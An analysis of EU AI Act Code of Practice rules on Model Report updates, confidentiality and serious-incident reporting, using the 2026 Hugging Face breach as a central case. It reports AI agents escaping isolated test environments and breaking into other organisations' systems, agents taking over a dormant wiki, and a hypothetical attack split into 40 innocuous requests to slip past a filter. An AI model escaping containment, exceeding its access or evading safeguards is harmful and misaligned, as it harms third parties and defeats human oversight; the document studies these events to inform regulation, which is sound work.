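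A company can skip the six-monthly update in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the company has identified.

An unchanged model can still become more dangerous, for instance if criminals find a new use for it. If the report's justification fails as a result, the company must update the report despite the exceptions. The exception for an upcoming release depends on the company's launch plans. If the launch slips by two months, the company no longer has a reason for skipping the update, which is already late.

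### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than an older one the company already understands, called a *safe reference model*. The company compares the two models separately for each risk.

A model can serve as the reference if it passed a full risk assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report, or if its provider released it before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, the company must know the model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider the risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models well. For another provider's model, the company needs all the information it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights. The rule for older models is generous, because a model released in June 2025 can qualify without a Model Report.

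The newer model must meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question. Second, the model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, the company knows of no difference between the models, such as weaker protections, that could foreseeably raise the risk much. The company may disregard small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

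Suppose a company releases a cheaper version of its main model. The new version scores 61 on cyber tests, 48 on biology and 57 on manipulation, while the main model scored 64, 48 and 52. The company can treat the new version as similarly safe for cyber and biological risks if the other conditions are met. But it has to keep up the six-monthly updates unless it can show that the five extra points on manipulation make no material difference.

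If a model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. For each risk where the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release. The company must still write a Model Report and justify the comparison there.

Small gains could add up if a company always compares a new model only with the one before it. If each of five successive models scores 2% higher than the one before, the fifth scores about 10% higher than the original (1.02^5 ≈ 1.10), though each step might look negligible. The AI Office should also ask for a comparison with the original.

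### Relief for small firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger companies that the EU calls small mid-caps, may give less detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They may also ask the AI Office for help with monitoring after release. Under the recitals, small firms may be exempt from some reporting commitments. The measures on timing don't give them longer deadlines.

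This is reasonable for a company with few staff and a model barely above the compute threshold. It is harder to defend for a company of 60 people with one of the world's most capable models, because the danger depends on the model, not on how many people the company employs. Another recital requires the level of detail to be proportionate to the risk, and the AI Office could use it to ask such a company for a report nearly as detailed as Google's.

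### One release, from notice to annual assessment

Suppose a company decides on 11 January 2027 to train its first model above the threshold, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It plans to release the model on 1 June and to add a web-browsing tool in September. The dates below do not account for public holidays.

| Date | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The company approves the training run and so knows that the model will pass the threshold |
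| 25 January | Last day for the Article 52 notice, which the company sends that day |
| 22 February | Last day to confirm the Framework |
| 1 March | Last day to send the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 22 February |
| 1 June | Release; the Model Report or an interim version is due |
| 22 June | Last day for the full Model Report if the company used the 15-day delay |
| 13 September | The company confirms a Model Report update, based on a new full assessment, for the browsing tool |
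| 15 September | Customers get the browsing tool |
| 20 September | Last day to send the updated report |
| 20 March 2028 | Next six-monthly update, counted from 20 September |
| 1 June 2028 | Annual assessment of the Framework |

In September the company has to finish its report before it releases the tool to customers, but the AI Office may not receive the report until five days after the release. Officials can therefore learn of a major change to a model after its users do.

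The March date depends on the six months restarting with each update, which seems the natural reading. If the company plans to release a stronger model on 10 April 2028, it can skip the March update because the new model is less than a month away. If it had never added the browsing tool or otherwise changed the model, it would have owed no six-monthly update.

### Fixed dates or triggering events?

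Fixed dates are easy to enforce, because the AI Office can see that a report due on 20 March hasn't arrived. When updates depend on events, the company has to notice that its own argument has failed and then admit it, which may mean withdrawing a profitable product. Fixed dates also help when small changes add up. If a company improves a model's tools every month and each improvement raises the model's success rate at a dangerous task by 7%, the rate is 50% higher after six months, although no single change seemed important enough to report.

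On the other hand, models can improve a lot between two dates. If the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it grows nearly threefold in six months and eightfold in a year. A Framework that was adequate in June could be out of date by autumn. Fixed dates can also lead to rushed tests, as Anthropic has argued. And when little has changed, a compulsory report mostly creates work for the people who write and read it.

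The Code requires updates both after certain events and on fixed dates, which seems better than either alone. The events should prompt an update when one is needed, and the fixed dates limit how long a company can overlook a problem. The weakest part is that the Code allows a "reasonable" time for an update after an event. A company may have to report a serious cyberattack within five days but has no fixed deadline for correcting the safety argument that the attack disproved.

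The AI Office could fix this without amending the Code. According to the European Commission, the Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and signatories have accepted that the safety chapter should be interpreted in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. The Office could, for example, treat 20 business days as reasonable unless the company needs more time for a study with human participants.

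### The AI Office and the Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office receives all of these documents. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies must submit them through EU SEND, a secure online platform. Article 52 notices, serious incident reports and the explanations that non-signatories owe go through the same platform. The AI Office can also ask for more information, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

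Signatories founded the Signatory Taskforce on 30 January 2026 so that companies would apply the Code consistently. It receives no filings, so a company can't meet a deadline by presenting its Framework at a meeting. The discussions can still affect what companies write, because members hear how the AI Office interprets a measure before they have to apply it. Members have also discussed pooling their capability forecasts.

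The July 2026 meeting appears to be the most recent one with a public account. CADE reported that the meeting ended with an overview of current work on the Code and a discussion of how to organise future meetings.

The deadlines haven't changed. In September 2026 the European Commission was still publishing the July 2025 text of the Code. Its October study of Commitment 8 interprets the rules on responsibility within companies but doesn't amend them. The AI Office's first regular review should take place by July 2027 if the two-year period runs from publication.

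### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and national authorities. The European Commission appoints them for renewable two-year terms, with at most three nationals of any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members include Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code. They know the text unusually well but may be slower than outsiders to see its faults.

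The panel's strongest tool is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the provider. The Commission may then choose to use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board.

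An alert can therefore prompt an investigation even if the company sees no reason to update its documents. But issuing an alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. This protects companies from poorly founded alarms, but it could also delay the response to an emergency. If only five members know enough about a new type of cyberattack to recognise the danger, they have to persuade 26 others.

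The Code doesn't list the panel as a recipient of the Framework or the Model Report. Members can gather information themselves, but for unpublished test results they depend on what the Commission or the companies share. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and how well people can still monitor models.

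### Confidentiality

Signatories have to submit the Model Report without redactions, even though it could help a competitor copy a training method or help a thief steal the model. The only exception is for redactions that national security law requires, which might include results from a classified test of nuclear knowledge. The Code gives no such exception for the Framework.

The AI Office must keep the documents confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, adds detailed rules for investigations. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must commit to confidentiality and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment.

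Confidentiality is harder to protect when the Commission needs one company's documents as evidence against another. For example, it might accuse company A of using outdated tests and cite company B's Model Report to show what better tests look like. Company A has a right to see the evidence, but the Commission redacts B's secrets in A's copy. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted version, and they may not pass its contents on to A. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

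The Commission may ask a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and provide a version without the confidential information. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the two disagree, the company has a week to object before the Commission makes a reasoned decision.

These protections seem strong enough to answer the argument that companies can't safely give a regulator the full text. A break-in is still possible, and the AI Office's systems will be an attractive target because they will hold descriptions of many leading developers' defences.

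### Public summaries and records

The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its protections. The summary of a Model Report must describe, in general terms, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A signatory whose models all count as similarly safe or safer doesn't need to publish either summary.

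The company first decides what it needs to publish, and it has little reason to publish bad news. Publication is arguably nearly always necessary for the most capable models, because outside researchers find mistakes that a small office would miss. This argument is strongest for test methods and safety margins, which other experts can criticise without learning how to carry out an attack.

Outsiders should at least be able to find out which models are covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. If a listed model's provider has signed the safety chapter but there is no public summary, a journalist or researcher can ask why.

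Signatories must also keep records that they don't routinely send to anyone. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and its safety measures, and what the signatory knows about how the model fits into larger AI systems. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep these records for at least ten years after release. They must also record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, but the text doesn't make clear whether the ten-year minimum applies to those records.

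Under the Code, companies keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but steps in an investigation can restart that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting any time in court. A company could therefore delete incident records without breaching the Code while a fine is still possible, unless the investigators have already asked for them.

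## What must a provider report after a serious incident?

After a serious incident, Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to send the AI Office a report with relevant information about the incident "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the Code. For signatories, this report is in addition to the Frameworks and Model Reports they send the Office even if no incident occurs.

The Act doesn't specify which information is relevant or how many days count as undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code specifies both for signatories. It is much less clear which events they must report, and lawyers still disagree about whether the best-known case, the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026, had to be reported.

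### Which events count as serious incidents

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
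- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens this a good deal. If a hospital's scheduling software loses urgent referrals and a patient dies while waiting for treatment, the software has indirectly led to a death.

The definition refers to AI systems, but the duty in Article 55 falls on companies that provide models. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that runs it, such as a chatbot or an agent with access to tools. This mismatch usually matters little, because a model can't hurt anyone until a system runs it. The text by Samwald and colleagues avoids the problem by using a test of whether the "involvement" of a signatory's model led, directly or indirectly, to the harm.

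If thieves copy a model's weights, no AI system has malfunctioned and nobody has come to harm yet, so the theft doesn't obviously fit any of the four outcomes in the Act. Under the Code, however, it is a serious cybersecurity breach.

Other companies run many of the systems, so a provider may also be among the last to hear of an incident. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

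### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 imposes a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical care. These providers report to national authorities. The Commission consulted on draft guidance and a separate template for these reports from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

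One event can trigger both reporting duties. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a large developer's model, and the tool rejects disabled applicants in breach of EU equality law. The software company would have to report to a national authority under Article 73. If the model contributed to the problem, its developer would also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55(1)(c).

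The draft guidance on Article 73 could influence how model providers interpret their own reporting duty, because both duties use the same definition. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft gives practical content to a term that had been abstract. But Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* objects that the draft concentrates on one system failing once, when some of the most serious risks come from several AI systems interacting. The breach at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents worked together, supports that criticism.

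The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

### The nine items of information

Under Measure 9.2, a signatory must report the following to the best of its knowledge:

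1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model played a part;
5. what material is available on the model's role;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which covers the model's inputs and outputs and any protections that failed or that someone got around;
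9. patterns from monitoring after release that probably have a connection with the incident, such as data on near misses.

The initial report contains the first seven items. If the signatory doesn't yet know something, it has to record what is missing instead of waiting for the answer. More severe incidents require more detailed reports.

The root cause analysis is likely to be the hardest part, because the company needs to know what the model received and produced at each step. Samwald and colleagues warn that this information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Signatories therefore have to record it before anything happens and keep it long enough to investigate incidents they discover late.

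The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Commitment 9 doesn't require the company to tell the victim, although other laws may.

### Deadlines for the initial, intermediate and final reports

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | In Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
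| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Not by name |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The Code's limits of two, ten and 15 days match those in Article 73, and it adds a five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved, so it must not wait for proof. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define them.

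This starting point favours companies that monitor their models less closely. If a model breaks into another company's network on 1 March and the provider notices on 20 March, the report is due on 25 March. A provider with better monitoring might have had to report by 7 March. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press. A company that doesn't know about an incident may be within its deadline for months. The AI Office would have to argue that the company breached its duty to keep track of incidents, which is also in Article 55(1)(c).

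Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. If a company learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious breach, and uses all the time allowed, it sends the initial report on 6 March and intermediate reports on 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, it sends the final report on 9 July, more than four months after learning of the breach. Intermediate reports must include new information as it becomes available, so the AI Office should get at least part of the root cause analysis before the final report.

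Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The signatory itself decides when it has done this. If it decides too early, the four-weekly reports stop even though the underlying flaw may remain.

A company can report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. This saves paperwork when one flaw in a model harms many customers in the same week. But a company could also present a series of breaches as a single event, so the AI Office should ask how many incidents each report covers.

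### The Commission's template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes it as a set of fields matching the information in Commitment 9, which providers can use to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). Non-signatories have no fixed deadlines, but the template is a good guide to what the AI Office considers relevant.

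act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official with four versions of the same report would have to work out their order from the contents. Providers can get around this by putting the status and date in the title.

### Admissions of wrongdoing and near misses

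A provider that isn't sure whether an event is serious enough to report has a reason to stay silent, since a report invites questions. To reduce that reluctance, the recitals of the Code state that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". act legal compares this to EU data protection law, under which reporting a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

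The principle protects the act of reporting, but the contents of a report can still count against the provider. If the root cause analysis shows that the provider never installed a protection described in its Framework, the AI Office is unlikely to ignore that.

Commitment 9 doesn't require separate reports for near misses. They appear only in the ninth item, as context for a serious incident that has already happened, though a near miss can also require a signatory to review its other documents. This keeps the number of reports manageable. A company that tests agents all day may see many blocked escape attempts, and regulators would soon stop reading the reports if they received one for each.

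The drawback is that the AI Office may hear about a warning sign only after the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff saw such a sign more than six weeks before the breach.

### The breach at Hugging Face

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) and *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) summarise the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in some of it.

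| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test have reached the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |
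| 31 July | Commission officials confirm that OpenAI told them before it went public |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the date of Hugging Face's announcement and cites the case as evidence that governments need better rules on sharing such information. The Indian Express reported the officials' statement in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

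If the breach was reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline was 24 July, counting from the suspicious activity, or 25 July, counting from the day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. The Commission knew by 21 July. OpenAI seems to have told the Commission promptly once it understood what had happened, though in a conversation rather than a seven-item initial report.

The AI Office could argue that OpenAI should have understood sooner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue. A company that knew this, and then read on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, had some reason to check its own agents. Even if the reporting period began that day, it would have ended on 21 July, and by then OpenAI had contacted the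 Commission. The May escape can't have started the period for the July breach, which hadn't happened yet. From what OpenAI has published, the May escape looks more like a near miss, which it didn't have to report separately.

OpenAI's public account would fill much of the Commission's template. It gives the dates, the victim, the models and the chain of events, and describes the response, including stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Metz and Stone report, on root causes, that the models lacked the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. The escape in May would belong under the ninth item if the provider interpreted "post-market monitoring" to include tests of models that weren't on the market.

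### What OpenAI filed

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to ECO, Virkkunen confirmed in November that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents. These accounts don't establish whether OpenAI used the template, when it filed, or whether it accepted that Article 55(1)(c) applied.

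At least some of the material seems to have arrived outside the formal procedure. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office judged them insufficient.

On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These were follow-up questions, and a complete set of reports under Commitment 9 would answer most of them. So either the reports had gaps, or the companies didn't consider every incident reportable.

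### Did the breach cause one of the four outcomes?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, because it led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. They link to the Lawfare article in support, although it takes the opposite view of this breach.

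Harm to property is the most plausible of the four outcomes in the definition. The agents copied private code, and Hugging Face had to contain the attack. But the company still has its code, and it is uncertain whether a loss of secrecy counts as *serious* harm to property. The fundamental-rights outcome might apply if the agents exposed personal data, because EU law treats the protection of such data as a fundamental right. OpenAI said the breach didn't affect its own customers' data, but that doesn't rule out exposure of other people's data. The infrastructure outcome probably doesn't apply, because it requires irreversible disruption and Hugging Face contained the attack.

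The duty to report probably applies even if nothing malfunctioned, as someone might argue of the OpenAI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised descriptions of those models as "rogue" because they were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them, as Common Dreams reported in *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. But the definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and a system that did what its training encouraged can still cause an incident.

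The case for reporting therefore depends heavily on whether a serious cybersecurity breach counts even when it causes none of the four outcomes. Measure 9.3 lists such breaches alongside the other harms. Fischer and Presta add that the Commission's guidelines for providers include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, though the guidelines aren't binding. But under the Code's own glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails wherever the two differ. A provider could therefore argue that the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four outcomes. The limit would still have a purpose on that reading, because a report on a cyberattack that destroyed valuable property would be due in five days instead of 15.

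The broader reading fits the Code's purpose better. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and cyber offence is one of the four risks they must all examine. It would be strange to require a company to study how its model might attack other networks but not to report an actual attack. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". Together, these points make a good argument that OpenAI, as a signatory, had committed to reporting the breach, but a weaker one that the Act required it to, because a voluntary code and non-binding guidelines can't add a fifth outcome to the Act's definition.

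The difference would matter most for a company that has not signed the Code. If its model carried out the same attack, the company could refuse to report it on the grounds that it caused none of the four outcomes. The AI Office could enforce its own reading of the Act, but the company could challenge that in court.

### Models used only inside the company

The second dispute is about the research model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin's October article reports lawyers' view that the Act therefore does not cover such testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. On the lawyers' view, OpenAI would not have had to report on a model it had never released, however much damage the model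 did.

The AI Office could get around the objection by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already put that model on the market. OpenAI described only the other model as "prerelease", which implies that it had. OpenAI was running Sol with reduced refusals, but the Code's glossary defines a "model" to include its versions with few or no safety mitigations, so the test version would still count as Sol. Measure 9.3 also covers indirect involvement, so it could apply even if Sol didn't do most of the work.

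The research model might even count as a version of the same model if OpenAI built both from the same original training run. Avcioglu reports only that the two were comparable in scale, not whether they shared that run.

There are also three broader arguments against applying the exemption, though none is conclusive. The exemption doesn't extend to tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did end up in the real world, but a provider could answer that an accidental escape isn't a test. Recital 115 of the Act refers to serious incidents caused by the *development* or use of a model, although recitals only help to interpret the Act and don't create duties of their own. Signatories of the Code have also accepted a reporting duty along "the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release, but the Code can't override an exemption in the law.

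The exemption has a reasonable purpose. Companies have to test dangerous abilities somewhere, and they may test less if every failed experiment brings in a regulator. But a duty to report serious incidents applies only once something has gone badly wrong, and an attack on another company is no longer a private experiment. Before release, companies also tend to test their strongest models with the fewest safeguards. If the duty didn't cover that period, the AI Office could miss the incidents from which it would learn most about the next generation of models.

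The argument about Sol depends on a link to a released model, which a future incident could easily lack. If the next attack comes entirely from a model that has never left the laboratory, the AI Office will have to rely on the broader replies. Virkkunen appears not to limit the reporting duty to incidents linked to released models, since ECO quotes her as saying that companies always have to report incidents. Her statement clearly shows what the Commission expects, but it isn't a court's interpretation of the Act.

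### Anthropic's disclosure and a report about a German wiki

Anthropic's case raises many of the same problems. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. It too had told the Commission before going public.

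OpenAI has also reported a less harmful event. On 7 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event met the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and it is hard to call a neglected website filling up with agents' messages serious harm to property. The Commission didn't disclose when the report arrived or which article it came under.

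Hennis suggests that the Code's assurance about wrongdoing made it easier to file, and that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had publicly promised to disclose more. If he is right, the AI Office is receiving some reports because companies under public scrutiny think it wise to send them. It can't count on such reports from companies that get little public attention, or in years when escaped agents are less in the news.

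## How do incidents and the three documents affect each other?

The AI Office learns from an incident report what a model did and whom it harmed. To judge whether the company should have expected this, officials need the Model Report, in which the company had argued that the risk was acceptable. If the incident proves that argument wrong, the company has to rewrite it.

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes evaluations, documents and incident reports as a single pipeline. Companies base claims about risk on their evaluations, the documents let other people check those claims, and incidents reveal where the evaluations and documents fell short. The Code connects these steps in Commitments 1, 7 and 9, but it doesn't set a deadline for every connection.

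### What an incident changes in the documents

After a serious incident, a signatory must investigate its causes and effects "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment" (Samwald and colleagues). The findings can affect five parts of the signatory's documents.

| Part | Possible effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks (Measure 2.1) | The company adds a risk it had missed | Whenever it identifies risks, it must consider serious incidents and near misses |
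| Risk estimates (Measure 3.4) | The company revises the probability or severity of harm | Whenever it estimates a risk, it must consider what it learned under Commitment 9 |
| Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Update | The incident or near miss materially undermines the justification |
| Framework (Measure 1.3) | Early assessment, then any necessary update | The incident or near miss probably means that a risk is not acceptable |
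| Timeline estimates (Measure 1.1) | New dates for the next tier | The old estimates are out of date |

Even one incident can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose that before release, a company is 90% confident that its safeguards are strong. It puts the chance of a serious breach at 2% per year if they are strong and 40% per year if they are weak. Its overall estimate is therefore 5.8% per year.

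A breach then happens within three months, which is about 24 times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones (12% against 0.5%). The company should now be about 73% sure that its safeguards are weak, and should raise its estimate of the chance of a breach in the next year to about 30%. If it attributes the breach to bad luck and keeps the old estimate, it needs to explain why.

An incident at one company can also create work for its competitors, because the triggers in Measures 1.3 and 7.6 include incidents with similar models. After the breach at Hugging Face, any signatory with a comparable model had reason to check whether its own models could escape from a test environment. Competitors may not know enough to check this well, because incident reports are confidential. The AI Office can pass on a warning, which signatories must take into account when they identify risks.

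An incident with one model can also affect a company's other models. A cheaper model may have received lighter treatment because it was no more dangerous than the company's main model. If an incident shows that the main model's risks are unacceptable, the main model no longer counts as a safe reference model, and the comparison no longer shows that the cheaper model is safe.

### What investigators can learn from the Model Report

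The Model Report is useful to investigators because the company wrote it before it knew what would go wrong. If a model failed to break out of a restricted network in every test but later broke out of one while working for a customer, the tests were misleading. Investigators should then also doubt other results the company obtained with the same methods.

If a protection failed, investigators can compare the root cause analysis with the Model Report's description of that protection and its limits. They may find that the company had disclosed a weakness that attackers later exploited, or that it had claimed a protection it never switched on. If no scenario in the report resembles the incident, the company probably overlooked a risk.

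An incident can show whether the company was monitoring the conditions under which its justification would fail. For example, a company might write that its justification depends on nobody removing the model's refusals. If people had been sharing a version without refusals on a public forum for two months before the incident, the company either didn't notice or didn't act.

Companies have a reason to list few conditions, or vague ones, because each condition is one more event that can force an update and one more sentence that investigators can quote. A company that leaves out a reasonably foreseeable condition doesn't meet Measure 7.2, but after an incident the company and the AI Office could argue for a long time about what was foreseeable. The AI Office would do better to question a short or vague list when it first receives the report.

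The company may not yet owe a Model Report for an unreleased model, such as the one behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. Investigators must then rely mainly on the Framework. They can check whether the company ran its lighter tests at the promised trigger points, but they have no detailed claims about that model to compare with what happened.

### Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5

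The Code requires signatories to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means watching how a model behaves from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. Under Measure 3.5, they must look for signs that a risk has become unacceptable or that the Model Report needs an update. The same monitoring supplies evidence for their timeline estimates. Under Measure 9.1, they must consider using the same methods to look for serious incidents.

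One observation can affect several documents. Suppose a company expected customers to let its model work alone for at most four hours, then finds that some leave it running for 30 hours. That is a material change in use, so the Model Report may need an update. If the model succeeds at these long tasks, the next tier may also be closer than the company forecast. If one of the sessions was a break-in, the company may also owe an incident report.

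The Code lists 11 methods that companies must consider, though they don't have to use all of them. They include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, searches of software repositories and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. However, a company that runs its own chatbot or agent must monitor the model there. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

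Except in unusual cases, a company can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The public might therefore read about a flaw before the AI Office receives a Model Report that accounts for it.

Monitoring is much harder when other companies run the model or anyone can download it. The provider has no logs from computers it doesn't control, so it depends on outside reports and publicly available evidence.

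On 17 July 2026 the AI Office explained to the Signatory Taskforce how analysing real-world use can support monitoring and risk assessment. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, information about real-world use can complement tests before release and help companies manage risks once a model is out.

Digital Magazin, which reports that the AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, goes further and says that a company that tests a model once and then stops no longer meets the Commission's expectations. That is right, because Measure 3.5 already required monitoring, but neither of CADE's accounts mentions a new duty to analyse usage in a particular way. Digital Magazin also expects small companies to struggle, since few of them have a team for continuous monitoring.

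The meeting took place a day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. Analyzing customers' use wouldn't have caught that attack, because it came from an internal test. To catch such attacks, companies need to monitor their own experiments as closely as they monitor their customers.

In late August, the AI Office made its first formal requests for information, which included questions about how companies monitor models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

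### An imaginary breach, day by day

An imaginary signatory sells access to a model that can carry out long tasks on its own. It states in its Model Report that a filter blocks 98% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A criminal group splits an attack on a logistics company into 40 requests that look harmless, and the model completes them all. The group wipes the company's servers and does so much damage that nobody disputes the signatory's duty to report the incident. The signatory learns on day 0 that its model was involved.

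| Day | What happens | What the AI Office knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company learns of its model's role | Only what is in the Model Report, including the 98% figure |
| 5 | Initial report | The victim, the damage, the model and the chain of events so far, but perhaps not why the filter failed |
| 33 | Intermediate report | The attackers split up their requests; the company is still investigating |
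| 50 | The company resolves the incident with a filter that examines whole sessions | Nothing new, because no report is due |
| 61 | A second intermediate report would be due if the incident were still unresolved | Its absence suggests that the company considers the incident resolved |
| 110 | Final report | The full root cause analysis, and related near misses |
| No fixed day | Updated Model Report | Why the company thinks the risk is acceptable now |

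The AI Office may therefore receive no incident report for 11 weeks, from day 33 to day 110. During most of that time, it has to trust that the company's repair works.

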